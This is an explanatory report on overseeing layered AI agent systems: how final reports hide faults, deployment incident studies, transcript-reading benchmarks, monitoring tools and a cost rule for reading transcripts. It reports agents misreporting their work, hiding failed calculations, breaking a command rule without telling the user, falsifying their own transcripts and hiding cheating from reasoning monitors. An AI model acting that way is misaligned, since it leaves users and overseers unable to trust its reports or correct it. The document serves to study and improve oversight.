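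The two measures also come from different tasks, so no group both scored high on the index and reviewed code perfectly in the same run. Nearly every group found nearly every error, so the review was too easy to reveal a difference between them. A proper test of the claim would use a harder review and measure both the transcripts and the results on the same job.

### How closely the chains resemble real systems

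Most of the chain experiments repeat a single isolated step. Each model gets the previous message and a fixed instruction, with no information about what the user wanted and no way to look anything up. An orchestrator in a coding tool has the user's request, can question a subagent and can open the files, so it may lose less information than the models in these chains. But a subagent condenses hours of work rather than a tidy 195-word article, and it could lose more in its first message than any of these models did.

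The models in these experiments also differ from those now used in layered systems. Mohamed and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion parameters, very small by current standards, and Singh and Pawar's first pipeline ran on GPT-4o mini. The order in which kinds of information were lost is more likely to hold for current models than the rates of loss, since a qualification takes up space in a short message whichever model writes it.

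An overseer can measure the rate for her own system, because it stores every message. She could take a few finished runs, list the important findings and qualifications in the subagents' transcripts, and count how many reached the final report.

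## Records of deployed systems and incidents

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories in which developers used coding agents for ordinary work. It identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early.

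### What the 22.58% measures

The percentage is a share of episodes, not of sessions or reports, and comes to about 3,640 episodes. If each had occurred in a different session, about 18% of sessions would have included a false report that the developer noticed. The actual share is probably lower, because some sessions presumably contained several. OverclaimBench measured the share of runs that ended in a misleading report, so the two figures can't be compared.

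To find the episodes, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each session and record, with quotations, every breakdown the developer had visibly objected to. The model then checked its own records and discarded those the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% genuine. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the process on 500 sessions, it found 362 episodes, compared with GPT-5.4's 340.

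In one episode, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature was complete. The developer tried it and got an error, because the database lacked a column that the feature needed.

That developer caught the false report by using the software. The six unread refund files in the ticket example would cause no such error, at least before the release, so the developer would have no reason to object and the analysis would count no episode. The analysis also leaves out cases in which a developer fixed the code without saying so. The second pass may have removed some real overclaims too. About 36% of the discarded records were allegations that the agent had not done something, when it might have done it outside the chat log. The 3,640 episodes therefore probably undercount the false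 reports in these sessions.

False reports made up 26.7% of episodes on the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, and 20.4% in code editors, where they tend to work more closely with the agent. This fits the idea that reports become less reliable as developers delegate more. But the two groups also used different agents for different work, and the sessions came from developers who had made their logs public, many of them probably early adopters.

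The share of episodes that were false reports grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes per developer message fell. The share can grow without false reports becoming more common. If 20 of 100 episodes are false reports and better models halve the other 80, the share rises from 20% to 33% while the number of false reports stays the same. The growth is also not statistically significant within code editors or the command line separately, so it may partly reflect the move toward command-line agents.

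After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had a 52% chance of containing another, compared with 34% after a session without any. This may be because some repositories are harder to work on or some developers complain more. Either way, a developer who has just caught a problem has a reason to check the next session more closely.

In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust, while 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91% and corrected itself in only 3%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the apparent safety of these agents depends on developers watching them, and they doubt that such supervision will work as agents run alone for longer. They may be right, but the 91% is weak evidence.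 Because an episode requires an objection, an agent that fixed its mistake before the developer noticed would usually not appear in the data.

### What Anthropic found in its own use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports informal comments from staff and outside testers who used early versions of the model. Both groups complained that it made up data and made confident claims that it later retracted. The outside testers also found that it sometimes investigated too little or did not fully carry out their instructions. Anthropic notes that not all of the comments matched its measurements.

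Anthropic also has software that reviews internal use of its models after the fact. The software found answers that seriously misled the user about how the model had reached them in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion usually means a single output of the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one run. At a rate of 0.01%, a run with 500 completions would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one such answer, if the cases were independent. The reported rate also leaves out any misleading answers the software missed.

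Before publishing the card, Anthropic asked another model, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of its alignment section with the company's internal discussions. The draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Mythos 5 flagged this as a shortfall, because internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 could relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Readers could not have discovered the omission from the draft alone. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and included it in the card.

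The review gives no figure for how often Opus 5 relays unverified claims. Anthropic said it planned to analyze multi-agent systems in future assessments, but its audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, still covered them only thinly. An experiment could measure the rate by planting false claims in subagents' messages and counting how often the orchestrator repeats, corrects or omits them. Unlike the later agents in Singh and Pawar's test, an orchestrator in a coding tool can open the files, so the experiment would also need to record whether it opened them.

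### Supervising a thousand agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger layered system. One lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with every step checkable by computer. Anthropic had published the first complete proof of this kind in September, after a researcher and dozens of agents worked on it for 11 days. The new team took 28.7 hours, and no researcher steered it.

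Nobody could have read everything the agents wrote. The September team produced roughly 6 billion tokens, and the new team produced a third as many. At the usual ratio of about three words to four tokens, the new team's 2 billion tokens come to about 1.5 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100,000 hours to read them, or 50 years of full-time work.

Anthropic used software to supervise the agents. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. The agents had 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and a grader checked the proofs they submitted.

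The grader makes it much less dangerous to relay claims without verifying them. If a helper wrongly told the lead that it had proved a statement, and the lead believed it, the grader would still find no valid proof. A false claim could waste the team's time but not become part of the finished proof. The ticket developer has no equivalent check, because a program can confirm that the refund code runs but not that it is secure.

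A valid proof also doesn't show what the agents did while producing it, such as trying to get around a restriction, which is a reason to keep the classifier and the monitor even when a computer can check the final product completely. Martin calls the project a toy experiment, and few jobs outside mathematics produce results that a computer can check so thoroughly.

### Cases in which the record changed the conclusion

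*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, published in July 2026 by the research institute Data & Society, describes how biologists and computer scientists in a fruit fly laboratory test AI agents on routine research tasks. In one task, a correct answer concealed a faulty method. The agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group.

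The agent produced a tidy file with numbers close enough to the correct ones to pass, and the scientists at first believed that it had succeeded. When they reviewed how it had reached the numbers, they found that it had used a single fly to stand in for the whole group. By chance, this fly moved at about the group's average speed. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer, and checking the first output would not have revealed this risk.

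Anthropic's monitoring found a case in which Opus 5's final answer hid a failed calculation. In its reasoning on a multiple-choice accounting question, the model subtracted 2,400 from 5,700 to get 3,300. The options did not include 3,300, so it guessed which one the answer key contained. It then told the user that subtracting the liabilities from the assets gave about $3,600. According to its reasoning, it left total liabilities out of the answer because the figure would have exposed the inconsistency.

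In another case from the same monitoring, a near-final version of Opus 5 had instructions not to fetch web pages with shell commands. It did so anyway after reasoning that the rule could not mean what it appeared to mean. It did not tell the user that it had broken the rule, so someone reading only the answer would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

An overseer would have needed different evidence to catch each of these problems. The scientists had to follow the calculation and know how people in their field normally do it. Someone who knew nothing about the task could have spotted the forbidden command in a list of commands. The accounting error was easiest to see in the reasoning text, which Anthropic doesn't return to outside developers in its original form, but a user who had the question could have found the error by doing the subtraction.

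All of these checks depend on the record being genuine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, found that agents had worked extensively on falsifying their own transcripts. A transcript that an agent can edit is another self-report, so logs need protection from the agents they describe, and overseers have good reason to check who can change the logs before relying on them.

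### What users can realistically supervise

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control", because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it. Passi and Singh argue that companies making such promises mistake the presence of a person for oversight. To intervene usefully, a user has to know what the system can do, see enough of what it is doing to tell when to interrupt it, and have real control over it.

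They warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The developer with forty reports a day could easily become one if her company gives her no time to check them.

Passi and Singh's main example is a question asking Microsoft's Magentic-One to name the two US cities where presidents were born that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Passi and Singh compare reading these messages to reading a research paper, and conclude that the information is too long, scattered and hard to interpret for users to review effectively.

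At 250 words a minute, the log would take about half an hour to read. That is far too long for a geography question that a person could answer with a list and a map, but it might be worthwhile before releasing software that handles people's money. An overseer also seldom needs the whole log. The ticket developer can search the payments subagent's tool calls in a minute or two to find out whether it opened the refund files. So the argument is convincing against reading the whole log but weaker against checking one specific claim.

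Either side can cite the fruit-fly case. The scientists caught the error by reviewing the record, so direct observation was possible. But their job was to test agents, and they knew exactly which method the agent should have used. A busy colleague who only wanted the average speeds might have accepted the file. This supports the argument that oversight requires time and expertise as well as access to a log.

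Watching a run live is harder, because the user has to interpret it before the agent moves on. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few signs that something has gone wrong, and the laboratory's lead researcher demonstrated one. In a task on how flies walk, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which move alternately when a fly walks. If the two lines don't alternate, the agent is working from the wrong data, and the researcher could see this in seconds.

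The same plot would not reveal another error he described. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0 and others 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting the numbering, every label shifts by one frame, but the legs still alternate and the plot still looks right. A good indicator therefore saves a lot of reading but covers only the errors that somebody anticipated.

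Users can also try to prevent errors by writing more detailed instructions before the run. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how detailed these should be. A short prompt let the agent choose its own method, while a long one might supply so much of the method that success revealed little about the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt but used more tokens. Detailed instructions also take time to write, even when they improve the work.

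The sessions Tang and colleagues collected suggest that users can supervise more than Passi and Singh's most pessimistic passages imply. Developers objected to false reports thousands of times, often because the next thing they tried did not work. But most of these sessions were short exchanges with one person present. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of multi-agent systems, and a user who returns to a finished run after several hours could not object while it was running.

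Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to let users click on part of an output and see the steps behind it. They want the organizations that deploy agents to set aside time for review and decide in advance who can stop a run or demand its records. Both proposals are sensible, particularly the second, because access to the steps doesn't help a developer who has no time to review them. But the fieldwork did not compare users with and without these arrangements, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

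### From incidents to rates

These cases became public because somebody noticed a problem and thought it worth describing. The fruit-fly team was looking for failures, Anthropic chose which examples to print, and METR investigated an attack because it was extraordinary. None of the published accounts includes a count of similar runs that were checked as carefully and found sound. Readers therefore can't tell how common misleading reports are, since three would be alarming if an overseer had read ten transcripts but reassuring if she had read 3,000.

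A single incident can reasonably change expectations by showing that something is possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It could conclude that it had been too confident without knowing how often such incidents occur.

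An overseer who wants to know how often her agents mislead her has to choose transcripts at random, including those from runs that seemed to go well. If she reads only transcripts that drew complaints, she will learn a lot about those failures but nothing about runs where nobody noticed a problem.

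## How well people and models read raw transcripts

A raw transcript helps an overseer only if whoever reads it can find what matters. Models often fail when they have to find every error in a run. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on transcripts it read in a single pass. The model located and correctly classified 22% of the errors in one set and 4% in another. When the same model had specific questions to answer about other runs and could search the record, its answers matched human judgments more than 97% of the time.

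### Questions about very long sessions

Some transcripts are too long for any reader to take in at once. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Parsing the Stream*, used twelve of their own working sessions with an AI agent, totaling 112 megabytes of text. The median session was about 6 million tokens long, more than any of their models could process in one go.

They wrote a program that follows a session's log as it grows and uses fixed rules to keep track of the tools used, the files touched and the errors. From this it produces a structured view of about 5,000 tokens per session. They then asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, 70 questions of six kinds:

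- what the user had last asked for
- how many turns the session had
- which tool the agent used most
- which files it had touched
- what the last error was
- which tool calls still had no result

With the structured view, Sonnet scored 0.87 out of 1 and Haiku 0.85. With the end of the raw transcript, both scored about 0.48, and reading it cost five to seven times as much. Haiku with the structured view beat Sonnet with the raw transcript, at a total cost of 8 cents compared with Sonnet's $2.37.

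The models were given only the last 100,000 characters of raw text, less than 1% of the median session. No reader could list every file an agent had touched from so little of its log, and the models scored between 0.13 and 0.20 on that question. They did much better on the user's latest request (0.83), which usually appears near the end. The experiment therefore measures how little of a long session fits within a fixed length limit more than it measures how well models understand raw text. A condensed log of the whole session, with the same length limit, helped somewhat, but the models still scored 0.25 to 0.33 lower than they did with the view.

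The questions also favored the view, because they asked for facts that the view displays by name. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that their program could have answered all six kinds of question without a model. They used models as stand-ins for people and did not test a reader that could search the full transcript. They consider the saving in tokens and cost the result most likely to carry over, if the view covers what the overseer wants to know.

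The view leaves out subagents, so it would show the ticket developer the files the orchestrator opened but not the 14 that the payments subagent opened. A version for layered systems would have to combine the records of all the agents. It would be a far better way to count files than reading the transcripts, but she still couldn't use it to determine whether the refund code was secure.

### Finding the step that went wrong

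Researchers have also tested whether models can diagnose a run from its transcript. TRAIL, a benchmark from 2025, contains 148 transcripts in which people marked 841 errors of 21 kinds. Most of the transcripts come from agents answering research questions, and 31 come from agents fixing software. When TRAIL was released, the best model scored about 11% on it.

Sanayei and colleagues compared a single reading of each transcript with Sauron, a program in which a model searches the transcript repeatedly and has to support each finding. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol.

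| Share of marked errors | Single reading | Sauron |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions: located | 55% | 73% |
| Research questions: located and classified | 22% | 44% |
| Software: located | 21% | 43% |
| Software: located and classified | 4% | 10% |

False alarms don't lower these percentages, so a model could score higher by flagging more of the transcript. Sauron also did better on a separate score that penalizes false alarms, by 0.53 to 0.46 on the research questions and 0.68 to 0.47 on software. It cost about $5.70 per transcript, compared with $2.70 for a single reading. An overseer who asked Sauron for every error in a software run would probably still get a list with large gaps.

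Another benchmark, Who&When, requires less of the reader, who knows that a team of agents failed and has to name the agent responsible and the earliest step that caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original scores for finding the step as 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short runs (9 steps on average) and 25% to 39% of the long ones (29 steps on average).

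Judging from the percentages, there were only about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the gap between 25% and 39% is just four long runs. Models were better at naming the right agent than at finding the right step. In the long runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and found the right step 36% of the time. That could help an overseer decide which subagent's transcript to open first. But Gemma 4B, a very small model, named the right agent in 61% of the long runs and found the right step in only 7%, so a reader can apparently often name the right agent without understanding the failure.

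Part of the difficulty may be getting a model's answers to reflect information already present in its internal activations. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open-weight models. For one, Qwen 7B, the classifier identified the failing step in 48% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. However, the classifiers were trained on labeled examples from the same benchmark, so they may have learned patterns in the labeling as well as signs of failure.

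In the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, always naming the last step as the error, without reading the transcript, was right 67% to 96% of the time. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, has a similar problem. According to *ReCast* (2026), its 12,326 failed runs were made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the cases where the outcome changed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, inserting the error also removed all reasoning from later steps, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the task as nearly solved for single-agent runs, but high scores on the affected part don't show that a model can diagnose ordinary failures, which lack this marker.

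Errors early in a run are especially hard to find. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool for coding agents that located 54% to 57% of errors near the middle of a run but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. When an error occurs in the middle, the reader can compare the sound steps before it with the faulty ones after it. If an agent misunderstands the task at the start, the rest of the run may follow logically from the mistake. An overseer can partly make up for this by closely comparing the first plan with the original request.

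Omissions are a more basic problem because there may be no faulty step to find. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs to look for an action that had made the goal unreachable, and could confirm one in only 66. In the others the agent had just stopped, usually with a fluent closing message. They also asked an older model, Mistral-24B, to judge whether each run had succeeded. It called 99% of the runs failures, and its stated probabilities ranked them no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of a database, and successful and failed runs could end with the same polite message.

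The payments subagent's 14 file reads may likewise all look reasonable, so a reader has to compare them with the 20 files it received.

### Asking a transcript specific questions

Sauron can make this kind of comparison because it starts with a list of criteria that the run should meet, for example that an agent consulted a certain bank account before reporting the total. A model searches the transcript and the finished work for evidence, one small piece at a time, then proposes claims and gives the location of the source for each. If a claim is an exact value, a program compares it with the source. If it requires interpretation, a model is given only the claim and the cited passage in a separate call, and judges whether the passage supports the claim.

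In one run, a user asked a personal assistant agent to track February's spending and update a savings report. The agent replied only that it had updated the report. Sauron found that the saved report listed the month's Amazon spending as $1,147, while the account data in the transcript showed $1,832.48. Neither the agent's reply nor the saved file would have revealed the error, because the correct figure was in the transcript.

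Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 such runs with 2,586 criteria that people had already graded. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it flagged 97% of the criteria that people had marked as failed, and 94% of its flags were right. It disagreed with people on 65 criteria, and all but three of the disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. It cost about $3 per run.

Two further tests show that access to the transcript helped Sauron a great deal, but that reading all of it added almost nothing to a targeted search. On a smaller set of criteria, Sauron scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines catching failures with avoiding false alarms. Its score fell by 0.15 without the transcript. When the model received the entire transcript at once, the score rose by only 0.01, at three times the cost.

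Some judging programs missed faults even with the full transcript. The researchers planted faults in 637 runs and paired each with a clean version. Sauron, a judging program, flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. Two other programs, which had the full transcript, flagged 74% and 84% of the faulty runs and 7% and 13% of the clean ones. For faults in which the agent's claims contradicted the finished work, both flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones. One had no access to the finished work, which helps explain its result.

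The team that built Sauron also planted the faults, and every run in these two tests came from one model working as a personal assistant. The comparison with TRAIL is also imperfect, since the tasks differ in more than the wording of the question. But other work has found similar results. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that tracing each claim back to its support located errors better than giving a model the full transcript. *CodeTracer* (2026) got better results with fewer tokens from logs arranged in a hierarchy than from raw logs.

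The ticket developer could turn her doubts into criteria, such as "an agent opened each of the six refund files" and "the library scan finished without an error." Sauron marks a criterion as failed unless it finds evidence that the run met it, so it would count the missing file reads against the run even though no line in the transcript mentions them. Like any fixed indicator, the list covers only the problems she thinks to ask about.

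### Developers inspecting failed runs

There is less evidence about how well people read these transcripts. Sheng and colleagues tested DiLLS, their layered summary tool, with 12 developers who had all worked on multi-agent systems. Each developer had 20 minutes to diagnose each of two runs in which Microsoft's Magentic-One had answered a question wrongly. They used DiLLS for one run and a plain chronological log for the other, and the researchers varied which run went with which tool.

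The developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. The tool helped them most in finding poor plans and planned steps that the agents had skipped. These are hard to see in a log because the plan and the actions can be far apart, and one participant complained about constantly scrolling between them. The payments subagent skipped a step of this kind when it left files unread.

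The counts are of failures that participants reported. Nobody checked them against an independent list of what had gone wrong, so some may have been mistaken. Developers agreed more when they used DiLLS. All three people who examined a run named the same 58% of its reported failures, compared with 20% for the log. They may have been right more often, or the tool's highlighting may have led them all to the same places. Their average confidence also rose, from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5, which would be a problem if the summary had left something out. Before using DiLLS, they had a five-minute tutorial and 15 minutes of practice.

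*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for comparing several runs of the same task. The tool divides each run into milestones, such as finding a required file, and shows which runs reached them. Five experienced developers spent about 70 minutes each with it, including exercises on an investment task. They rated the mental demand at 2.8 out of 7, and one said that comparing logs line by line used to take hours. The test shows that the developers liked the tool, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether they found more errors with it.

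A separate case study better illustrates how a summary and a raw log can work together. A developer used InconLens to find out why repeated runs of the investment task had failed. From the tool's summary, she learned that agents kept searching the same websites without getting anywhere. This helped her decide where to look, but she needed the raw log to find the reason, which was that the agents could not pass a test meant to block automated visitors. She then suggested having the orchestrator recognize when an agent is stuck and switch to another method sooner.

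In both studies, the developers already knew that the runs had problems. An overseer who receives a confident final report has no such warning and may read less suspiciously. A more realistic test would mix successful runs with failed ones and count both false alarms and missed failures.

### Summaries of more transcripts than people can read

A person can use a tool like DiLLS to inspect one run, but not a million. To review the training of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used tools based on an earlier model, Opus 4.8, to summarize about 1.5 million training episodes and then pick out patterns across the summaries. Claude models read about 400 of the transcripts in full, and people examined the notable claims.

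The clearest problem was that Opus 5 stated answers confidently when its reasoning could not support them. In one puzzle about folding a cube, its reasoning showed that it was guessing "B" because the puzzle looked familiar. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, although its reasoning contained no such analysis. Users could not see the guess from the answer, but the training review found this kind of mismatch. Anthropic also found that the model often added fixes, tests and files that nobody had requested, especially when coding. In every episode that the reviewers read in full, the model disclosed these additions, though sometimes only in part.

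This is good evidence that summaries can reveal patterns nobody would find by reading a few transcripts, but weaker evidence that a pattern is absent. Anthropic saw little sign of highly surprising actions, but models read the full transcripts of fewer than 3 in 10,000 episodes, and Anthropic's account includes no estimate of what the summaries missed. The summarizer was also an earlier Anthropic model and may share some of Opus 5's blind spots.

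Summaries have also helped in a test with known answers. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords, and had other models monitor them. The monitors usually caught between 65% and 85% of the tasks. A single command can be hard to judge, since copying photographs to another folder may be a backup or the first step in stealing them. Detection improved by up to 13% when the monitor summarized each interaction and then combined the summaries into one account, with a larger gain for the newer of two monitoring models.

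The success rate covered only harmful tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. An overseer also needs to know how often layered summaries lead to false alarms about ordinary work. The models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so current monitors may well do better.

Unlike the agent, a summarizer has no unfinished work to gloss over. It can also link each statement to the line that supports it, so the overseer can check a surprising sentence without reading the whole transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp similarly link entries in their structured view to the underlying events. Their program also stores a digital fingerprint of the original text of each message and tool result, so anyone can detect later changes. The fingerprints would not help if an agent had falsified the transcript before the program read it.

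An agent could add links to its own report too, which would make its claims easier to check but wouldn't prevent omissions. Every sentence in a summary of the payments subagent's run could link to a real file read, and the summary could still leave out the six files the subagent never opened. Sauron's separate check of interpretive claims raised its F1 score by 0.03, which suggests that some cited claims went beyond their sources.

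### What the reasoning text leaves out

Many of these methods rely partly on the agent's visible reasoning. Tian and colleagues found that monitors usually caught fewer harmful tasks when they could not read this reasoning. In the case of the copied photographs, the commands alone looked harmless, but the agent mentioned in its reasoning that it was copying the photographs secretly. In a few cases, however, the reasoning led a monitor to excuse a harmful action.

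Visible reasoning can also leave out what influenced an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning often read like an ordinary solution to the problem.

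More recent models still do this to some extent. Anthropic reports that unfaithful reasoning fell in Opus 5, but the training review found cases where the final answer differed from the reasoning without explanation. In one, the model was estimating how likely some code was to compile, and it repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its reasoning but then answered 0.82. Someone reading the transcript could notice the mismatch but could only guess at its cause.

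When Opus 5 used a forbidden command to fetch a web page, Anthropic's tool for translating internal activations into phrases produced words such as "deceptive" and "dishonest." These words don't prove that the model knew it was breaking the rule, but an overseer who read only its visible reasoning might have accepted its argument that the rule did not apply.

Anthropic found more illegible reasoning in Opus 5 than in Opus 4.8, although the training review found none of the dense private notation seen in Claude Mythos 5. Outside developers usually get only a summary of the reasoning, so they are less able to notice when the original was confused.

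Sanayei and colleagues cite research by Bowen Baker and others, who found that models penalized during training for reasoning that a monitor flags can learn to hide the evidence of cheating. Because the penalty depends on what the model writes, the model can avoid it by either not cheating or not mentioning the cheating. If it only stops mentioning it, the monitor flags fewer problems while the cheating continues. A developer who wants to use reasoning text as evidence therefore has good reason to score the model's actions and finished work in training, rather than use a monitor's rating of its reasoning.

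An overseer can still use the reasoning as a lead. If the libraries subagent wrote that the scanner had failed and that nobody would mind, she would know to check the scanner's output. She still needs to check it if the reasoning never mentions the scanner.

### When the orchestrator reads the transcripts

An orchestrator can also read its subagents' transcripts, which might help it avoid relaying false claims. But the text it reads normally stays in its context, which it works from at every later step, whereas a person can close a transcript and move on.

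*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a coding session with four subagents. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. It then retrieved one subagent's full raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, instead of a short status message. The same thing happened at a second check. When Garg asked what had used the most tokens, the orchestrator ranked these two checks above the subagents' duplicated work. Garg had no token counts to confirm this, so his account shows that the checks were wasteful but not that they used the most tokens.

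He was more worried about the effect on the orchestrator's later decisions, which he did not measure. Other experiments suggest his concern is reasonable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 96.0% to 14.7% as the description of its environment grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. In their own experiment, an agent had to follow a chain of 120 files and add up a number from each. With its full history in view, it got the total right in 8 of 30 runs, even though the history contained every number. When they also told it to keep a running note at each step, it succeeded in all 30, at about a seventh of the cost. They designed the task alongside their own system, but the running note required only an extra instruction.

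The harm probably depends on the transcript's length. Giving Sauron's model the entire transcript slightly improved its accuracy, but the runs in its main test had a median of only 53 recorded events. An orchestrator that directs several subagents for hours would collect far more text.

Garg now tells his orchestrator not to fetch a full transcript for a simple status question. To verify a claim, an orchestrator could search for the relevant tool call, or start a separate agent to read the transcript and return an answer with the supporting line. In the ticket run, the orchestrator would then receive the scanner's one-line error message and could rerun the scan, without keeping the libraries subagent's full transcript in context for the rest of the job.

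## Working out how much of the raw record to read

An overseer should read a transcript when the loss she can expect to avoid is greater than the cost of reading. In symbols, reading pays when

p × d × L > c.

Here *p* is the probability that the final report hides a fault that matters, and *d* is the probability that reading the transcript reveals it. *L* is the loss she avoids by finding the fault, and *c* is the cost of reading. Vets who test cattle for disease face the same trade-off. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes adding the cost of testing to the expected cost of a missed infection and looking for the best balance between them.

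### A rule for one transcript

Suppose the ticket developer needs 20 minutes to read a transcript and her time costs $90 an hour, so *c* is $30. She would notice a hidden fault 60% of the time, and finding it would save $500. These figures are invented, as are all the inputs to the examples below unless a source is named. Reading is then worth $300 × *p*, so it pays when *p* is above 10%. The threshold moves a lot when one input changes:

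| Change | Reading pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 10% |
| The loss is $5,000 | 1% |
| The loss is $40 | Never |
| She notices only 30% of faults | 20% |
| The check takes two minutes and costs $3 | 1% |

The last row is a reason to start with the quickest check that could settle the question. Searching the payments subagent's tool calls for the refund files takes about two minutes, and for that one fault it works better than reading everything.

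The hardest input to estimate is *p*, the share of reports that conceal a serious fault. It is lower than the share of reports that are misleading, because many misleading reports conceal no serious fault. If 20% of reports are misleading and a quarter of those conceal a serious fault, *p* is 5%. In OverclaimBench, 55% of runs ended in a misleading report, but that figure would be a poor starting point for estimating *p* in everyday work.

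*L* is the loss that reading avoids, which may be much smaller than the damage the fault could do. If tomorrow's tests would catch the fault anyway, reading today avoids only the loss from finding it a day later.

If *p* starts at 10% for a transcript and she reads it without finding a fault, *p* falls to about 4%, because she would have noticed 60% of faults. A second reader who is equally good and makes independent mistakes would then be worth $30 only if the loss were more than about $1,175.

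The rule counts only the benefit of detection, so it leaves out any deterrence of the kind that inspection games describe.

### Reading before an irreversible action

Suppose an agent is about to delete old customer records that have no backup. There is a 2% chance that it has made a serious mistake that its report doesn't mention, such as selecting current customers, and the mistake would cost $20,000. If reading the transcript has a 60% chance of revealing the mistake, reading it before the deletion is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × $20,000, or $240. After the deletion, the transcript is just as informative, but the developer can do less about what she finds. Finding the mistake might still save $1,000 by starting the recovery sooner, so reading is worth only $12.

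If making the agent wait costs $50, the total cost of reading first rises to $80, still well below $240. But for a change she can undo in a minute, the delay could easily cost more than the mistake.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) included timing in a test of monitors, which are models that read an agent's run and flag harmful behavior. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag comes after the agent has committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the harm. In one transcript, a user leads an agent through the theft of employees' passwords in small steps. The agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a flag at message 71 would be correct but too late to prevent the harm.

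The median window in which a flag counted was ten messages when a user split a harmful request into parts, but only two when an attacker had planted an instruction in something the agent read. A person watching live could hardly react within two messages, so an overseer needs software that stops the agent before it runs an irreversible command and waits for her answer. Models wrote these transcripts and simulated the tools, so real attacks may leave more or less time.

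### How many transcripts to sample

With many runs, the overseer has to decide how many to read as well as which ones. If a fault occurs in a fraction *r* of runs, each randomly chosen reading finds one with probability *r* × *d*. The probability that *n* readings all find nothing is (1 − rd)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% chance of catching at least one fault, and the solution is approximately

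n = 3/(r × d).

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Rate of the fault | Readings if she notices every fault | Readings if she notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 60 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 |

At 20 minutes each, 600 readings take 200 hours, and 6,000 take about a working year. Random reading is therefore a good way to find common faults but impractical for very rare ones. A better reading tool can help as much as more time, because doubling *d* halves the number of transcripts she needs.

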